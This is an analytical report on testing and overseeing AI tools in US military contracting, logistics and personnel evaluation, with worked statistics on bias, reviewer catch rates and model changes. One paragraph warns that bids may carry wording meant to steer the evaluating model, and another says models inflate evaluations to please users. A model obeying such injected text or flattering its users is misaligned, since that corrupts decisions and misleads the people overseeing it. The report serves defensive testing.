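These standards don't require a tool to give the same result twice. Two boards of human evaluators could also reasonably reach different conclusions about the same bids. But if nobody saved the output, a judge can't tell what the evaluators saw, because running the tool again may produce something else. TRAX filed its complaint 14 months after the Army issued the solicitation, and a supplier can replace a model several times in that period.

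An agency that uses such a tool should therefore save the following as the evaluation proceeds.

| What to save | Why it matters in a dispute |
|---|---|
| The bids as the tool received them, including their order | A conversion error may have dropped a table, or the order may have affected the result |
| The full prompt, standing instructions and evaluation criteria | The tool may have applied a criterion that was not in the solicitation |
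| The model's version and settings | The same product name can cover different models |
| The passages that retrieval supplied | The model may never have seen the relevant page |
| Every output, including those the evaluators discarded | Somebody could have rerun the tool until it favored one company |
| Each evaluator's own finding, with a page reference | This is the judgment that the agency has to defend |

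The last row is the most important. A saved output can prove that a tool wrote something, but not that the statement is true or that an official agreed with it for good reasons. One way to check the file is to remove everything the tool wrote and see whether the remaining findings, page references and reasoning still support the award. A column of ticks beside the tool's findings is not enough on its own.

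Some solicitations already tell bidders that AI may be used to evaluate proposals. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* describes one from US Special Operations Command, which said it might use AI to summarize proposals, check compliance and highlight possible strengths, weaknesses and risks, but reserved all final judgments for government personnel. This division of work is sensible, but it doesn't show whether anyone compared the AI's summary with the bid. Without that comparison, a weakness the AI identified wrongly can affect the final decision.

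A bidder who suspects that an agency used AI may have trouble proving it. In a dispute brought by the contractor CAN Softtech, the Court of Federal Claims (2024) granted only part of a request to add missing evidence to the government's record. According to the opinion as excerpted by OrangeSlices AI, the court presumes that the agency's record is complete, and the protester needs "clear evidence" of a gap. TRAX may therefore have to show that records of AI use exist before it can see them.

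The contractor Salient CRGT had earlier alleged that part of the Defense Department used AI instead of employees to evaluate bids. GAO treated the allegation as abandoned and dismissed it in January 2026, according to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award*. The article also cites David Timm, a partner at Burr & Forman, who warns that such cases will be harder to prove if agencies don't report bid evaluation as a "high-impact" use of AI under the White House rules.

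An agency that keeps no logs because it thinks this is safer would be taking a risk. The Eleit case shows that an agency can lose because its record explains too little. Crowell & Moring's *COFC* describes a 2021 case in which the court sanctioned the government for handling the record in a "piecemeal and improper" way.

David Smalley, who works for the defense AI company Seekr, argues in *Evaluating contract bids with AI?* (2026) that a win for TRAX could call into question awards well beyond White Sands in which AI researched, evaluated or summarized proposals. Seekr has an interest in how agencies choose AI tools, and the court could order a new evaluation without deciding anything about AI. Alan Chvotkin, a procurement lawyer, told Federal News Network that he hoped agencies would disclose in the solicitation where they will use AI, and disclose afterward what people did to validate its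 recommendations.

### Running the same bids many times

A contracting office can test a tool on a finished competition before using it on a live one. Experts first read the bids without the tool and agree on a list of strengths and weaknesses, each with a page reference. Testers then run the tool on the same bids many times, changing the order of the bids. Three bids can be ordered six ways, so running each order 20 times makes 120 runs.

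Suppose, for simplicity, that a test with two bids gave these invented results.

| Order | Runs | Tool prefers bid A | Tool prefers bid B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| B first | 50 | 22 | 28 |

The tool chose A in 62 of the 100 runs. But an office that ran it once would have an 80% chance of getting A if A was listed first, and only a 44% chance if B was listed first. The tool chose the first-listed bid in 68 runs, 18 more than expected if order had no effect.

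Two of the models that Norman and colleagues tested as graders had position biases of roughly this size, and Yagubyan's graders sometimes reversed their verdicts when given the same pair again. Those studies mostly had small or older models grade answers to questions, so the office can't use them to predict how a current model would treat two proposals of several hundred pages each, and has to measure that itself.

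Averaging over both orders would cancel the position bias, but it would leave an official with a 62-to-38 preference and no reason for it that GAO would accept. If the ranking flips this often, the office shouldn't use the tool to rank bids. The tool may still be good at finding the pages that deal with each criterion, and evaluators can check those results.

Testers should record how often each finding appears, separately from the ranking, because a tool can produce the same ranking every time while reporting a different false weakness in each run. A false weakness that appears in 10% of runs will probably not appear in a single run, but has an 88% chance of appearing at least once in 20. Testers should also record whether the cited page supports each finding, because a weakness that appears in all 120 runs can still be false, since the tool may misread the same sentence every time.

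A language-model tool run 120 times on the same bid may report a particular weakness in only 12 runs. Discarding every finding that appears in fewer than half the runs would remove many random false findings, but also real problems that the tool seldom detects. Keeping every finding would include nearly all the false ones. The only safe rule is for a person to check each finding against the bid, however often it appears.

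The Army recorded 15 strengths and weaknesses for TRAX and Southwest Range under the two technical headings. If a tool had produced them, and each had an independent 2% chance of being false, the chance of at least one false finding would be 26%. Checking only a sample could easily miss it, and checking all 15 would take little time for a contract of that value.

Checking page references doesn't reveal the strengths that a tool missed, because those have no reference to check. Testers can use the experts' list to count how many items the tool missed and see whether it missed more for one company than for another. On live bids, at least one evaluator should read the proposals before seeing the tool's findings.

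The TRAX decision also suggests some difficult test cases:

- A proposal gives a 97% retention rate for an old contract and promises 100% for the new one. Testers count how often the tool reports the wrong figure.
- A phrase such as "mirroring" appears in a section on one topic. Testers check whether the tool uses it to criticize the company's plan for another.
- Two bids describe the same management structure in different words. GAO requires agencies to treat bidders equally, so a strength for one should be a strength for the other.
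- The same bid appears twice under different company names. Any consistent difference between the two results is a fault.

Testers should give human evaluators the same cases, some with the tool and some without it, because people also make these kinds of mistakes.

Bids are untrusted input. Bidders want to win, and a model reads their text along with its instructions, so it may respond to wording meant to influence it. The tool should treat everything in a bid as material to evaluate, never as an instruction, and the office's security staff should test whether it does. The tool should not be able to change scores or send messages by itself.

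### The Defense Logistics Agency's bots

Evaluating a large bid takes months and several people see the result, whereas routine ordering involves far more decisions, each of which gets much less attention. The Defense Logistics Agency buys and distributes fuel, food, spare parts and medical supplies for the armed forces. The description of its June 2026 video *The Human-AI Advantage* (Chada, 2026) refers to "automating millions of acquisition actions". An error rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 wrong actions per million.

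Konkel (September 2026) reported in *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* that nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots" were already running autonomously at the agency. Most of them are probably much simpler programs than language-model agents that place orders.

The agency had used almost the same number ten months earlier for something else. Molinaro (2025), in *LEAD-ing the future of logistics*, reports "nearly 200 automations" and describes them as robotic process automation, which follows rules written by people. It counts about 56 AI models separately, some still in development or testing. In May 2020, before ChatGPT existed, FedScoop's *For the Defense Logistics Agency, it's all about the RPAs* reported 82 of these automations.

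The agency may have built another 200 bots with language models in those ten months, or added language models to the old ones, but its chief information officer, Adarryl Roberts, was still distinguishing AI from automation in February 2026. *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality* (Mahoney, 2026) reports his view that AI systems were not yet completely trustworthy and should help people decide instead of deciding for them. In March, in the Defense Logistics Agency's *A conversation with the chief information officer* (2026), he described the "digital employee" as a future assistant that would help staff with work they already do.

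The agency hasn't published a list showing which of its tools use language models. Its descriptions suggest the following division.

| Tool | What it probably runs on | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 200 automations | Written rules | Compare each result with the exact expected one, and repeat after every change |
| About 56 AI models | A mixture, including models that predict demand or failures | Compare predictions with what happened |
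| Loggie and the virtual assistant for customers | Probably a language model, at least in part | Ask each question in many wordings and compare the answers with the order records |
| Planned digital employees | Probably language models connected to other systems | Run complete jobs in a copy of the ordering system and check what changed |

The old methods still work for the rule-based bots. Bots don't get tired, and in that sense Molinaro is right that some of them run around the clock "without human error", but they can still apply a wrong rule to every order or read the wrong field after another system changes its screens. The agency is replacing its core business software, which is a good reason to rerun the bots' regression tests.

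Roberts's customer-service example is also easier to test than bid evaluation. Customers often ask where an order is or when it will arrive, and the agency's records contain the answer, so a program can check thousands of replies against them. But the records may be wrong, as they were for many F-35 parts. Customers can also cancel orders through the new portal. If the assistant gains that ability, testers need to check that it cancels the right order and never treats a question about canceling as a request to cancel.

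Roberts has told others not to wait for perfect data, arguing that people already make decisions with imperfect data. That is fair when an experienced buyer reviews an assistant's suggestions. The buyer may notice that a request for 6,000 filters should have been for 60, but a digital employee working alone might order all 6,000. A fixed limit on quantity and cost, enforced by ordinary code, would catch the worst of these errors even if the model never improved.

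The checks the agency has described fit the older bots best. DVIDS's *Bot boost* reports that their developers follow coding standards and use standard templates, checklists and playbooks. Molinaro adds that the automation program must meet cybersecurity and audit standards. For AI, GovCIO Media & Research's *DLA CIO* reports that Roberts called multifactor authentication and the department's zero-trust architecture foundational. Zero trust continually verifies users and devices. Both measures help keep intruders out of the ordering system, but they wouldn't stop an authorized agent from ordering the wrong part.

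The remaining safeguard is human judgment, which the agency promises in its video for every "mission-critical decision". The agency doesn't appear to have said which orders count as mission-critical, how many a person reviews, or how often reviewers correct them. It could start with an inventory that records, for each bot, whether any step uses a language model, how much money the bot can commit and whether someone can reverse its actions. If a bot uses a model only to read suppliers' emails, the agency would then test that step repeatedly and could keep its ordinary tests for the part that fills in the order.

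## Personnel files and official reports, and what human review catches

A losing bidder has a strong reason to look for errors in an evaluation and can challenge them in court. Errors in personnel files and official reports are less likely to be found. Soldiers have to notice a false statement before they can contest it, and few will contest praise they didn't earn. A legislator who reads a wrong figure in a Pentagon report usually has no other copy of the data to check it against. The services therefore rely on whoever signs the document to catch errors, and they don't appear to have published how many errors signers catch.

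### What people write with these tools

In Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026), Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot, writes that leaders across the armed forces use language models for evaluations, awards, memos and counseling statements (written records of a leader's talk with a subordinate about performance). His evidence is "a quick Google search", so the article shows that the practice exists but not how common it is.

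Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military-Specific AI Tools Aim to Ease Admin Workload* describes a startup's marketplace of AI agents that can help with Air Force performance briefs and award forms. *Performance Evaluation*, a page on the unofficial proof-of-concept site Semper Admin, lists prompts for Marine fitness reports, which evaluate sergeants and above. One prompt drafts the narrative for an adverse report, and another scans a draft for prohibited comments. That scan could catch a banned phrase but wouldn't show whether a claimed achievement happened.

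Larger systems are coming. Salesforce says the Defense Department and the Army's Human Resources Command have approved its agents for work with sensitive information, according to *Pentagon ready to deploy Salesforce AI agents for admin tasks* (Terrill, 2026). Like other security approvals, this one doesn't measure accuracy.

Some tools sort people instead of writing about them. In 2023 the Army's Human Resources Command used a machine-learning algorithm to choose which officers to invite to compete for battalion command. The algorithm went through the files in less than 18 hours, compared with up to eight weeks for people, according to DefenseScoop's *How the Army built an algorithm to generate invitations for battalion commander selection* (2023). The Army is now trying a similar screen on promotion boards for sergeants. The Air Force is automating background work for its officer boards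 but is "not letting AI pick", its senior enlisted leader, David Wolfe, said in Military Times' *Air Force experimenting with using AI for promotion boards* (2026). These screens may not use language models, but they process evaluations that supervisors may now write with language models.

Emil Michael's figure of five staff hours instead of 200 for a report to Congress is only an illustration. He names no report and describes no measurement in the transcript of Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026). The potential saving is large, since *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites figures showing that Congress required about 1,400 reports from the department in 2020, up from 500 in 2000.

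Five hours is not long to both produce and check a report. If a report makes 200 factual statements and an analyst needs five minutes to trace each one to its source, the checking alone takes about 17 hours. With those hours added to Michael's five, the department would still save almost 90% of the original time, so it could check the report thoroughly and keep most of the benefit.

### Who is supposed to check the drafts

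The written rules make users responsible for checking the output. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) warns that the tools are non-deterministic and may be inaccurate, biased or incomplete. Marines must verify any output before official use, and they are accountable for the result. The U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024) calls for a "robust review process", which "may include" human expertise.

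The Army's doctrine writers have a stricter rule. Lawrence reports that an official on the doctrine project said people would review every line a model produced, and that this works only if they "know their business". In one case the writers kept only one sentence from three paragraphs of model output. A supervisor with many evaluations due at once is unlikely to be so selective.

A June 2026 article, *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress*, found it unclear how the department reviews these reports for accuracy, and the department did not answer a request for comment. According to DefenseScoop, Jacob Glassman told a short-handed team to use GenAI.mil and "do the best you can", and the team later called its report the best in five years. He did not describe any checking of the report. A staff shortage makes the tool attractive, but it can also leave fewer people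 who know the subject well enough to correct the tool's output.

At the Hudson Institute event, Michael also cited training as a safeguard against hallucinations. About 50,000 people had taken an hour-long course with Google, and there was a waiting list. That was about 3% of the 1.5 million users Michael claimed, although some of the others may have had different training.

Commands have a reason to measure how much time they save. In a March 2026 memo, the Navy Department asked sailors, Marines and civilians to document their productivity gains and compete over them, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy Turns AI Adoption into ROI Competition*. A unit could do well by checking the tools' output less, unless the competition also counts errors.

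These documents may also be hard to study later. Semper Admin's *Practical SI Use for Marines*, from the same unofficial site, says that Marines must label images and video altered with AI but don't have to label written products. If that is right, a promotion board can't tell which evaluations a model drafted, and a researcher can't compare those evaluations with the rest.

### Two faults that need two tests

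If a supervisor's notes state that a sergeant kept 12 trucks running during an exercise, a draft that changes 12 to 20, or adds an award the sergeant never received, contains a false statement. From the same notes, the tool might also write "led the maintenance of 12 trucks" for one sergeant and "helped to maintain 12 trucks" for another. A supervisor might accept either sentence. But if the tool tends to write "led" for men and "helped" for women, it treats them unequally without writing anything plainly false.

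A tool can treat people unequally or put false information in their files, and either fault can occur without the other. For example, a tool that adds the same made-up award to everyone's file treats people equally, but every file is then wrong.

To test for false statements, an office needs files in which the facts are known. Testers can write notes about fictional soldiers or use verified old records. They run the tool several times on each file, split the drafts into statements and mark each one as supported, unsupported or contradicted by the file. They also list the important facts each draft left out, because a missing combat deployment could hurt a soldier as much as an invented reprimand. The office should decide beforehand which errors are material, meaning they could change a board's opinion of the soldier.

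The test notes should include some mediocre performances. Burke points out that language models tend to tell users what they want to hear, so a supervisor who asks for a strong evaluation may get one whatever the notes contain. Testers can count how often the model changes "met the standard" to "outstanding".

For a report to Congress, the equivalent test is to trace every figure to its source and recalculate the totals. Omissions matter too, because a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the paragraph on a program's two-year delay, which may be what legislators most need to know.

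### The paired test

To check for unequal treatment, testers make two copies of a file that differ only in the soldier's name, sex or unit, and run both through the tool. They repeat this with many files. If the tool gives a yes-or-no result, such as whether to recommend a soldier for early promotion, each pair can end in one of four ways. These are invented results for 500 pairs.

| Result | Pairs |
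|---|---|
| Tool recommends both versions | 280 |
| Tool recommends neither | 170 |
| Tool recommends only the man's version | 35 |
| Tool recommends only the woman's version | 15 |

The 450 pairs with matching results cancel out. The measure is the difference between the other two groups, divided by the number of pairs:

(35 − 15) / 500 = 4 percentage points

The tool recommended 63% of the men's files and 59% of the women's, although the files were otherwise identical. The 95% confidence interval for this 4-point gap is about 1 to 7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the tool gives scores instead, testers average the difference between the two scores in each pair. If it writes text, officers who don't know which version they are reading can score both drafts.

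Because the tool can give different results for the same input, testers should also run some pairs of identical copies. If 8% of those pairs disagree, random variation would account for most of the 10% disagreement in the table. But random changes should favor men and women about equally often, so a lopsided split would still be evidence of bias. Disagreement between identical copies is also a problem in itself, since a soldier's recommendation shouldn't depend on which run the supervisor kept.

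The Marine Corps message of January 2026 kept personally identifiable information off GenAI.mil, but according to Semper Admin, a newer authorization permits 36 categories of it, including names and Social Security numbers. A supervisor writing an evaluation can still leave out the name, which is probably the simplest protection, though pronouns would have to be removed too.

One year, the Army's algorithm for command boards missed more than 30 officers, whom people then had to add to the list. Major General Hope Rampy, who leads Human Resources Command, blamed the wording that certain branches, such as military intelligence, use in their evaluations, according to Task & Purpose's *Army promotion boards will use AI to ‘augment’ selection process*. Removing branch names from the files might not have helped, because the algorithm could still have marked these officers down for the way their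 supervisors wrote.

According to MeriTalk, the Army's newer tool for sergeants ignores names, race and branch. It would therefore pass a paired test in which two copies of a file differed only in those details. A better test would describe the same achievements in the usual style of two branches and compare the scores.

Rampy also said that retraining had reduced the number of wrongly excluded officers to fewer than five a year. This is an encouraging example of human review correcting a machine. But the figure includes only the officers whom reviewers noticed. If reviewers have come to trust the algorithm and look less carefully at the files it rejects, the figure would also fall. To check for this, the Army could have a board read a random sample of rejected files without knowing that the algorithm had rejected them.

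Paired tests also miss bias in the notes a tool is given. If a supervisor's notes describe a woman's work less generously than a man's, a tool that treats both sets of notes alike will pass that difference on.

### The medical chatbot pilot

The nearest published military evidence on unequal treatment concerns medicine rather than personnel decisions. CDAO and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence organized a red-teaming exercise, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts took part, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’*. They tested three well-known language models on summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. The participants were volunteers from the military health system who used fictional cases and didn't know which models they were testing.

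They reported more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases, some of them related to demographics. The department wouldn't give details, and it didn't name the models or say which groups fared worse.

The 800 findings average about four per participant, but nobody can calculate an error rate from them without the number of conversations. Red teams look for failures, so they find them more often than ordinary users would. Several people may also have reported the same fault, and the findings are only potential problems. The exercise shows that clinicians can find apparent bias in these models when they look for it, which is a good reason to look for it in evaluations, but it can't be used to estimate how often a drafting tool would favor one sergeant over another.

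The exercise may prove more useful for the work that follows it than for its own findings. Fox reports in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* that CDAO planned to turn the results into datasets for testing future products and to write a playbook for similar exercises elsewhere in the department. A personnel command could follow the same plan with supervisors, promotion-board members and fictional soldiers. It should add paired files so that it can measure how often problems occur as well as list them.

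### What gets past a reviewer

Suppose supervisors use a tool to draft 100,000 evaluations, and 4% of the drafts contain one material error. That is 4,000 errors. If reviewers catch 70% of them, they correct 2,800 and sign 1,200. In general, the number that gets through is:

errors passed = drafts × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

| Drafts with a material error | Share that reviewers catch | Errors passed per 100,000 drafts |
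|---|---|---|
| 4% | 70% | 1,200 |
| 4% | 50% | 2,000 |
| 2% | 70% | 600 |
| 2% | 40% | 1,200 |

All of these rates are invented. In the last row, a new model makes half as many errors, but just as many reach the files as before because reviewers see fewer mistakes and start to skim. An office that tested only the model would report a big improvement.

A second reviewer would probably catch a smaller share of the remaining errors than the first reviewer caught. If the second also caught 70%, independently of the first, only 360 errors would remain, but the two are unlikely to be independent. A commander who reads a polished evaluation already signed by a captain sees the same plausible text and knows less about the sergeant. The errors the captain missed are probably also the hardest to see.

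Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Psychologists studied it in pilots and other operators of automated systems long before language models existed, but a supervisor reading a draft evaluation does a rather different job from a pilot watching instruments. Supervisors who write an evaluation from scratch have to remember what the sergeant did that year. When they read a finished draft, they can easily check only whether it sounds right, and language models are especially good at producing text that does.

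Professional responsibility doesn't reliably prevent this. Burke recalls two New York lawyers whom a judge sanctioned in 2023 after they cited court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They were accountable for the filing, much as a Marine is accountable for a fitness report, and looking up the cases would have exposed the error. But one well-known failure doesn't show how often such errors get through, and the Army's reviewers did find the missing intelligence officers.

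None of the services appears to have published an experiment on how many errors supervisors catch in drafts written by a language model. The 70% in the example could be far too high or too low, and the figure matters as much as the model's error rate. The same evidence seems to be missing for supervisors who vet repairs and officials who make the final judgment on bids.

Human review is even worse at catching unequal treatment. A supervisor who reads a single draft saying that a sergeant "helped to maintain 12 trucks" cannot know that the tool would have written "led" if the name had been different, so even a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve it. Someone has to compare many drafts to find the pattern.

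### Measuring review with planted errors

Testers can use planted errors to measure how well reviewers catch mistakes in drafts, just as they can with mechanics. Experts first check and correct a set of drafts. Testers then put one error into some of them, such as a changed number, an invented course, an achievement that belongs to another soldier or a missing deployment. The reviewers work at their normal pace with their usual notes. Afterward, testers calculate the catch rate for each kind of error. They also count the true statements that reviewers wrongly removed, because a reviewer who deletes everything doubtful would catch every false claim but ruin many good evaluations.

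If reviewers find 70 of 100 planted errors, the 95% range for the catch rate is about 61% to 79%. At those rates, between 840 and 1,560 of the 4,000 errors in the example would get through. The range is wider if the results are clustered, for example if ten reviewers each read ten of the planted errors.

If half of the drafts in the test contain errors, reviewers soon learn to expect them and read more closely than they would at work, where 24 drafts in 25 are fine. The planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, so the test needs many drafts or has to run for several months. Reviewers will also be more careful if they know that they are being tested that day. It is better to tell them that some drafts during the year will contain planted errors, without saying which. Testers must then stop every planted error before it reaches a real file.

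Testers can also use the results to help estimate how many real errors remain, a method known in software testing as error seeding. If reviewers catch 70% of the planted errors and 2,800 real ones, there were probably about 4,000 real errors, so about 1,200 got through. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Testers should copy the planted errors from mistakes the tool has made, because people who invent errors tend to make them too obvious.

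Testers can measure automation bias by giving two groups of reviewers the same drafts and telling one group that a model wrote them and the other that a colleague did. If the first group catches 60% of the errors and the second 70%, believing that a model wrote the drafts lowered the detection rate by ten percentage points. The result could also go the other way, since people who have heard a lot about hallucinations may check a model's work more carefully than a colleague's. A third group could write the evaluations from the notes, which would show what errors people make without a draft.

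The same method can show which changes improve detection. These seem the most promising:

- The tool shows the supervisor's own note beside each statement it supports, and marks any statement that has no note behind it.
- The supervisor lists the sergeant's main achievements before seeing the draft. This should help most with omissions, which leave nothing on the page to notice.
- Ordinary code checks dates, ranks, courses and awards against the personnel record, so that the supervisor can concentrate on what no database holds.
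- The sergeant reads the draft. Nobody knows the facts better, although sergeants have little reason to correct errors in their favor.

Knowing the subject probably matters more than any of these. The Army's doctrine official and Burke both make that point, and it is a reason not to pass the review to a clerk who has never met the sergeant.

An office can compare them using about 120 planted errors in each group. If the results are independent, that would give it an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 85% in the share of errors caught. That improvement would cut the errors passed in the example from 1,200 to 600, as much as halving the model's error rate would.

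### Evaluations that people write

Defenders of these tools can fairly reply that human-written evaluations are not very good either. Supervisors inflate them, and two supervisors may describe the same performance quite differently. Burke gives two examples of false statements that people wrote and other people signed. Burke's first award for changing posts arrived two years late and had plainly been written for another officer, with only the name replaced. Burke also cites a 2015 study which found that many leaders skipped the required quarterly counseling and made up the dates.

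The services know that their evaluators need help. GAO recommended that the Navy plan regular training on its evaluation system for all officers. The Navy agreed, but the recommendation is still open, and the planned changes run through 2028.

At present, a good sergeant whose supervisor writes badly may lose out to an average one whose supervisor writes well. A drafting tool could narrow that gap, but if every evaluation becomes fluent and enthusiastic, promotion boards will find it harder to tell sergeants apart. Burke's objection is that subordinates may have little trust in feedback from a machine, even when it is correct, and may conclude that their leaders don't care about them. The services would have to ask soldiers about this, because an accuracy test wouldn't measure it.

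As with repairs, comparing finished work done with and without the tool would answer many of the remaining questions. A service could randomly assign supervisors to write evaluations with or without the tool, for soldiers whose duty records are complete enough to check the evaluations against. Graders who don't know which evaluations involved the tool would then compare each one with the records and count the false statements, omissions and exaggerations. Two supervisors who know the same soldier could each write an evaluation, to show whether the tool makes them agree more often. The service should also compare how long each group took, including checking, and run paired tests on supervisors as well as on the tool. If the supervisors with the tool made fewer material errors and treated people at least as equally, an error rate of 1.2% would be a poor reason to reject it.

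The Army has planned a similar pilot before. Federal News Network reported that Human Resources Command had used software to score thousands of past evaluations and would compare the results with those of a traditional selection board. Board members would then spend about three days on quality control instead of three weeks reading files. Such a pilot usefully shows whether the software's results match the board's, but the board sees only the evaluations. If a supervisor exaggerated, the exaggeration would distort both results in the same way. The trial of a drafting tool therefore needs the duty records.

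Reports to Congress would be easier to compare, because many of them appear every year. An auditor could take the report that Glassman's team praised and the four previous editions, remove anything that shows which one involved GenAI.mil, and trace a random sample of figures from each to the source documents. A second reader, perhaps a committee staff member, could judge whether each report answered what Congress had asked. Five reports wouldn't prove much about the other 1,400 or so, but checking them would test the department's favorite example and take an auditor a few weeks.

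## Keeping assurance valid when models and agents change

Suppose the depot's repair assistant has passed its tests and mechanics use it every day. Three months later, the supplier replaces the model. The assistant looks the same on screen, but nobody has tested it with the new model.

### Why a test result expires

A test result applies to one combination of model, standing instructions, documents, search settings and use. Any of these can change without anyone deciding to field a new tool. For example, if mechanics complain about long answers and an administrator tells the assistant to keep them under 50 words, it may leave out safety warnings.

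Users also find new purposes for a tool. Mechanics who trust the assistant on trucks may start asking it about trailers, and a clerk may use a job-description tool to write award citations. The software hasn't changed, so nobody runs a regression test, but the old error rate no longer applies to the new uses.

Not every change needs a full retest. A depot could use rules like these.

| Change | Minimum retest |
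|---|---|
| New model from the supplier | All saved questions, on the old and new models |
| New standing instructions | All saved questions, because instructions can affect every answer |
| New revision of the manual | Questions on the changed procedures, plus a sample of the others |
| New search settings | Questions for which an expert has marked the correct page |
| New purpose | A new set of questions drawn from that work |

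The January 2026 memorandum's target of deploying new models within 30 days leaves time to retest a model on saved questions, but not to compare finished repairs. Suppose the depot has 500 saved questions and another 598 about brakes, the number it needs to show an error rate below 0.5%. If an expert takes five minutes to grade each answer, grading takes about 92 hours, or a little over a week for two people. The first test takes much longer because someone has to collect the questions and check the answer key. The repair comparison might need 2,300 repairs in each group, too many to complete in 30 days.

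If the portal's staff use the whole 30 days for security and integration, the depot can't start its own retest until the new model is live. The portal could solve this by offering the old and new models together for a month or two.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

In this invented example, testers put the same 500 questions to the old model and the new one.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
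|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 400 | 30 |
| Old model wrong | 40 | 30 |

Accuracy rises from 86% to 88%. To judge whether the improvement could be due to chance, testers can use McNemar's test, which ignores the 430 questions on which the models did equally well or badly. If neither model were better, the other 70 should split about evenly. With b as the number of errors fixed and c as the number of new ones:

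χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 30)² / 70 = 1.4

The result would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level. A split at least as uneven as 40 to 30 would happen by chance about 28% of the time.

The models may still differ in accuracy, since the 95% range for the change runs from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 5.3. With a different set of 500 questions for each model, the range would be wider, from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 6.2. If the models kept differing on the same share of questions, the depot would need about 2,700 questions for an 80% chance of confirming a two-point improvement.

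Whatever its average score, the new model fails 30 tasks that the old model got right, or 7% of the old model's successes. These failures may be more dangerous than the old ones, because mechanics who have had good answers to a question for months have little reason to check the next answer.

Some of the 70 changes may be random, since the same model can answer differently on a second run. Testers should therefore run all 70 questions again, perhaps ten times on each model. If the old model answers a question correctly all ten times and the new one never does, the new model has lost an ability. If both are right six times out of ten, the old model was already unreliable on that question, and the first comparison happened to pair a correct answer from the old model with a wrong one from the new.

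### Deciding whether to switch

The manager should read the 30 new failures before looking at the average. If most are clumsy sentences and the 40 fixes correct several wrong torque values, the depot should probably switch. If three of the 30 are wrong brake torques, it should not switch for brake questions, even if the overall improvement is significant. It might keep the old model for those questions, or show mechanics only the manual page.

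The developers may be able to fix the 30 failures by editing the instructions. But the edits may break other answers, so the depot then needs new questions to retest the tool.

Pinning a version means the supplier agrees to keep serving the same model until the depot is ready to move, which gives the depot time for this work. The depot should also save the instructions, documents and search settings it uses with the model, because changing them can change a pinned model's answers. Pinning can't last forever because suppliers retire old models. It also keeps known faults and security weaknesses in use. The June 2026 presidential memorandum restricts unapproved changes in national security systems. The depot's unclassified assistant probably isn't one, so the depot would need a similar promise in a contract or from the portal.

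While the old model is still in service, the depot can run the new one in the background on the same live questions, showing mechanics only the old model's answers. Experts grade the answers where the models disagree, plus a sample where they agree, because both models can make the same mistake. If the model is part of an ordering agent, the background copy must not be able to place orders, or the depot will receive duplicates.

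A staged release then gives the new model to a few mechanics first. If the depot handles 2,000 questions a week and 5% go to the new model, it answers 100 in the first week. A fault that affects 1% of answers has a 63% chance of appearing in that week and about a 95% chance of appearing within three weeks. Someone also has to notice the fault, so experts should grade many of these early answers.

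If the new model does badly, the depot rolls back to the old version, preferably using a procedure it has already practiced. Rollback prevents further errors from the new model but doesn't fix trucks whose bolts mechanics have already overtightened. The depot needs logs of which mechanics received which answers from the withdrawn version so that it can recheck the trucks they worked on.

### Agents that users build

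Nobody can do all this for the 100,000 agents that personnel had reportedly built on GenAI.mil by April 2026. Testing each agent for one hour after a model update would take 100,000 hours, about a year's work for 50 people. DefenseScoop reports that Jacob Glassman, the official who gave the number of agents, also spoke of staff losses and described the remaining employees as "pressurized to use it" and "innovating on their own".

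The department doesn't appear to have published rules on who owns, tests and retires each agent. Service members usually change posts every few years, so an agent can easily outlast its builder's time in the office. Colleagues may keep using it even though nobody understands its instructions or updates its documents, while the portal moves it to a new model.

What an agent can do is a better basis for rules than how clever it is. One possible scheme would be:

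| What the agent does | Who owns it | How the owner tests it | When it shuts down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts text for its builder | The builder | Checks a few real examples by hand | After 90 days without use |
| Answers questions for a whole office | The head of the office | Reruns saved questions after each model change | After a year, unless the owner renews it |
| Changes records or spends money | A named official who can stop it | Runs complete jobs in a copy of the live system before release and after each change | When the owner leaves, until a successor accepts it |

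Most of the 100,000 probably belong in the first row. The portal could enforce the shutdown dates automatically and block anyone from sharing an agent or connecting it to another system until someone has accepted the stricter duties.

Builders also need somewhere safe to test their tools. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534* (2025) reproduces a law that required the department to set up a task force on AI "sandboxes" by April 1, 2026. Sandboxes are isolated environments in which people with little technical skill can build and evaluate AI tools without affecting live systems. The task force has to list existing sandboxes, make them available and write guidance for users. The law doesn't require anyone to test an agent in a sandbox before using it at work.

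### Limits that work when the model is wrong

Even a well-tested agent will sometimes make mistakes, and success rates fall as jobs get longer. The depot can limit the damage with controls that don't depend on the model's judgment.

The first safeguard is to restrict the agent's permissions. An ordering agent needs to read the parts catalog and create orders, but it doesn't need to change suppliers' bank details or delete old records. It should also have its own account. If it uses a clerk's account, no one can tell from the logs whether the clerk or the agent placed an order.

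Ordinary code can check each order before it goes out. It can reject a part that doesn't fit the truck on record, a quantity far above normal use, or a second order for the same repair. These checks belong in the ordering system rather than the prompt, because the model has to interpret an instruction like "never order more than ten" and may stop following it after an update.

An agent's spending needs a total cap as well as a limit on each order. With a limit of $1,000 per order and no total cap, an agent stuck in a loop could place 500 orders and spend $500,000. A daily cap of $10,000 would hold the loss to $30,000 if the fault began on Friday morning and nobody noticed until Sunday night. The Defense Logistics Agency's planned digital employees would need much larger caps, which makes the other checks more important.

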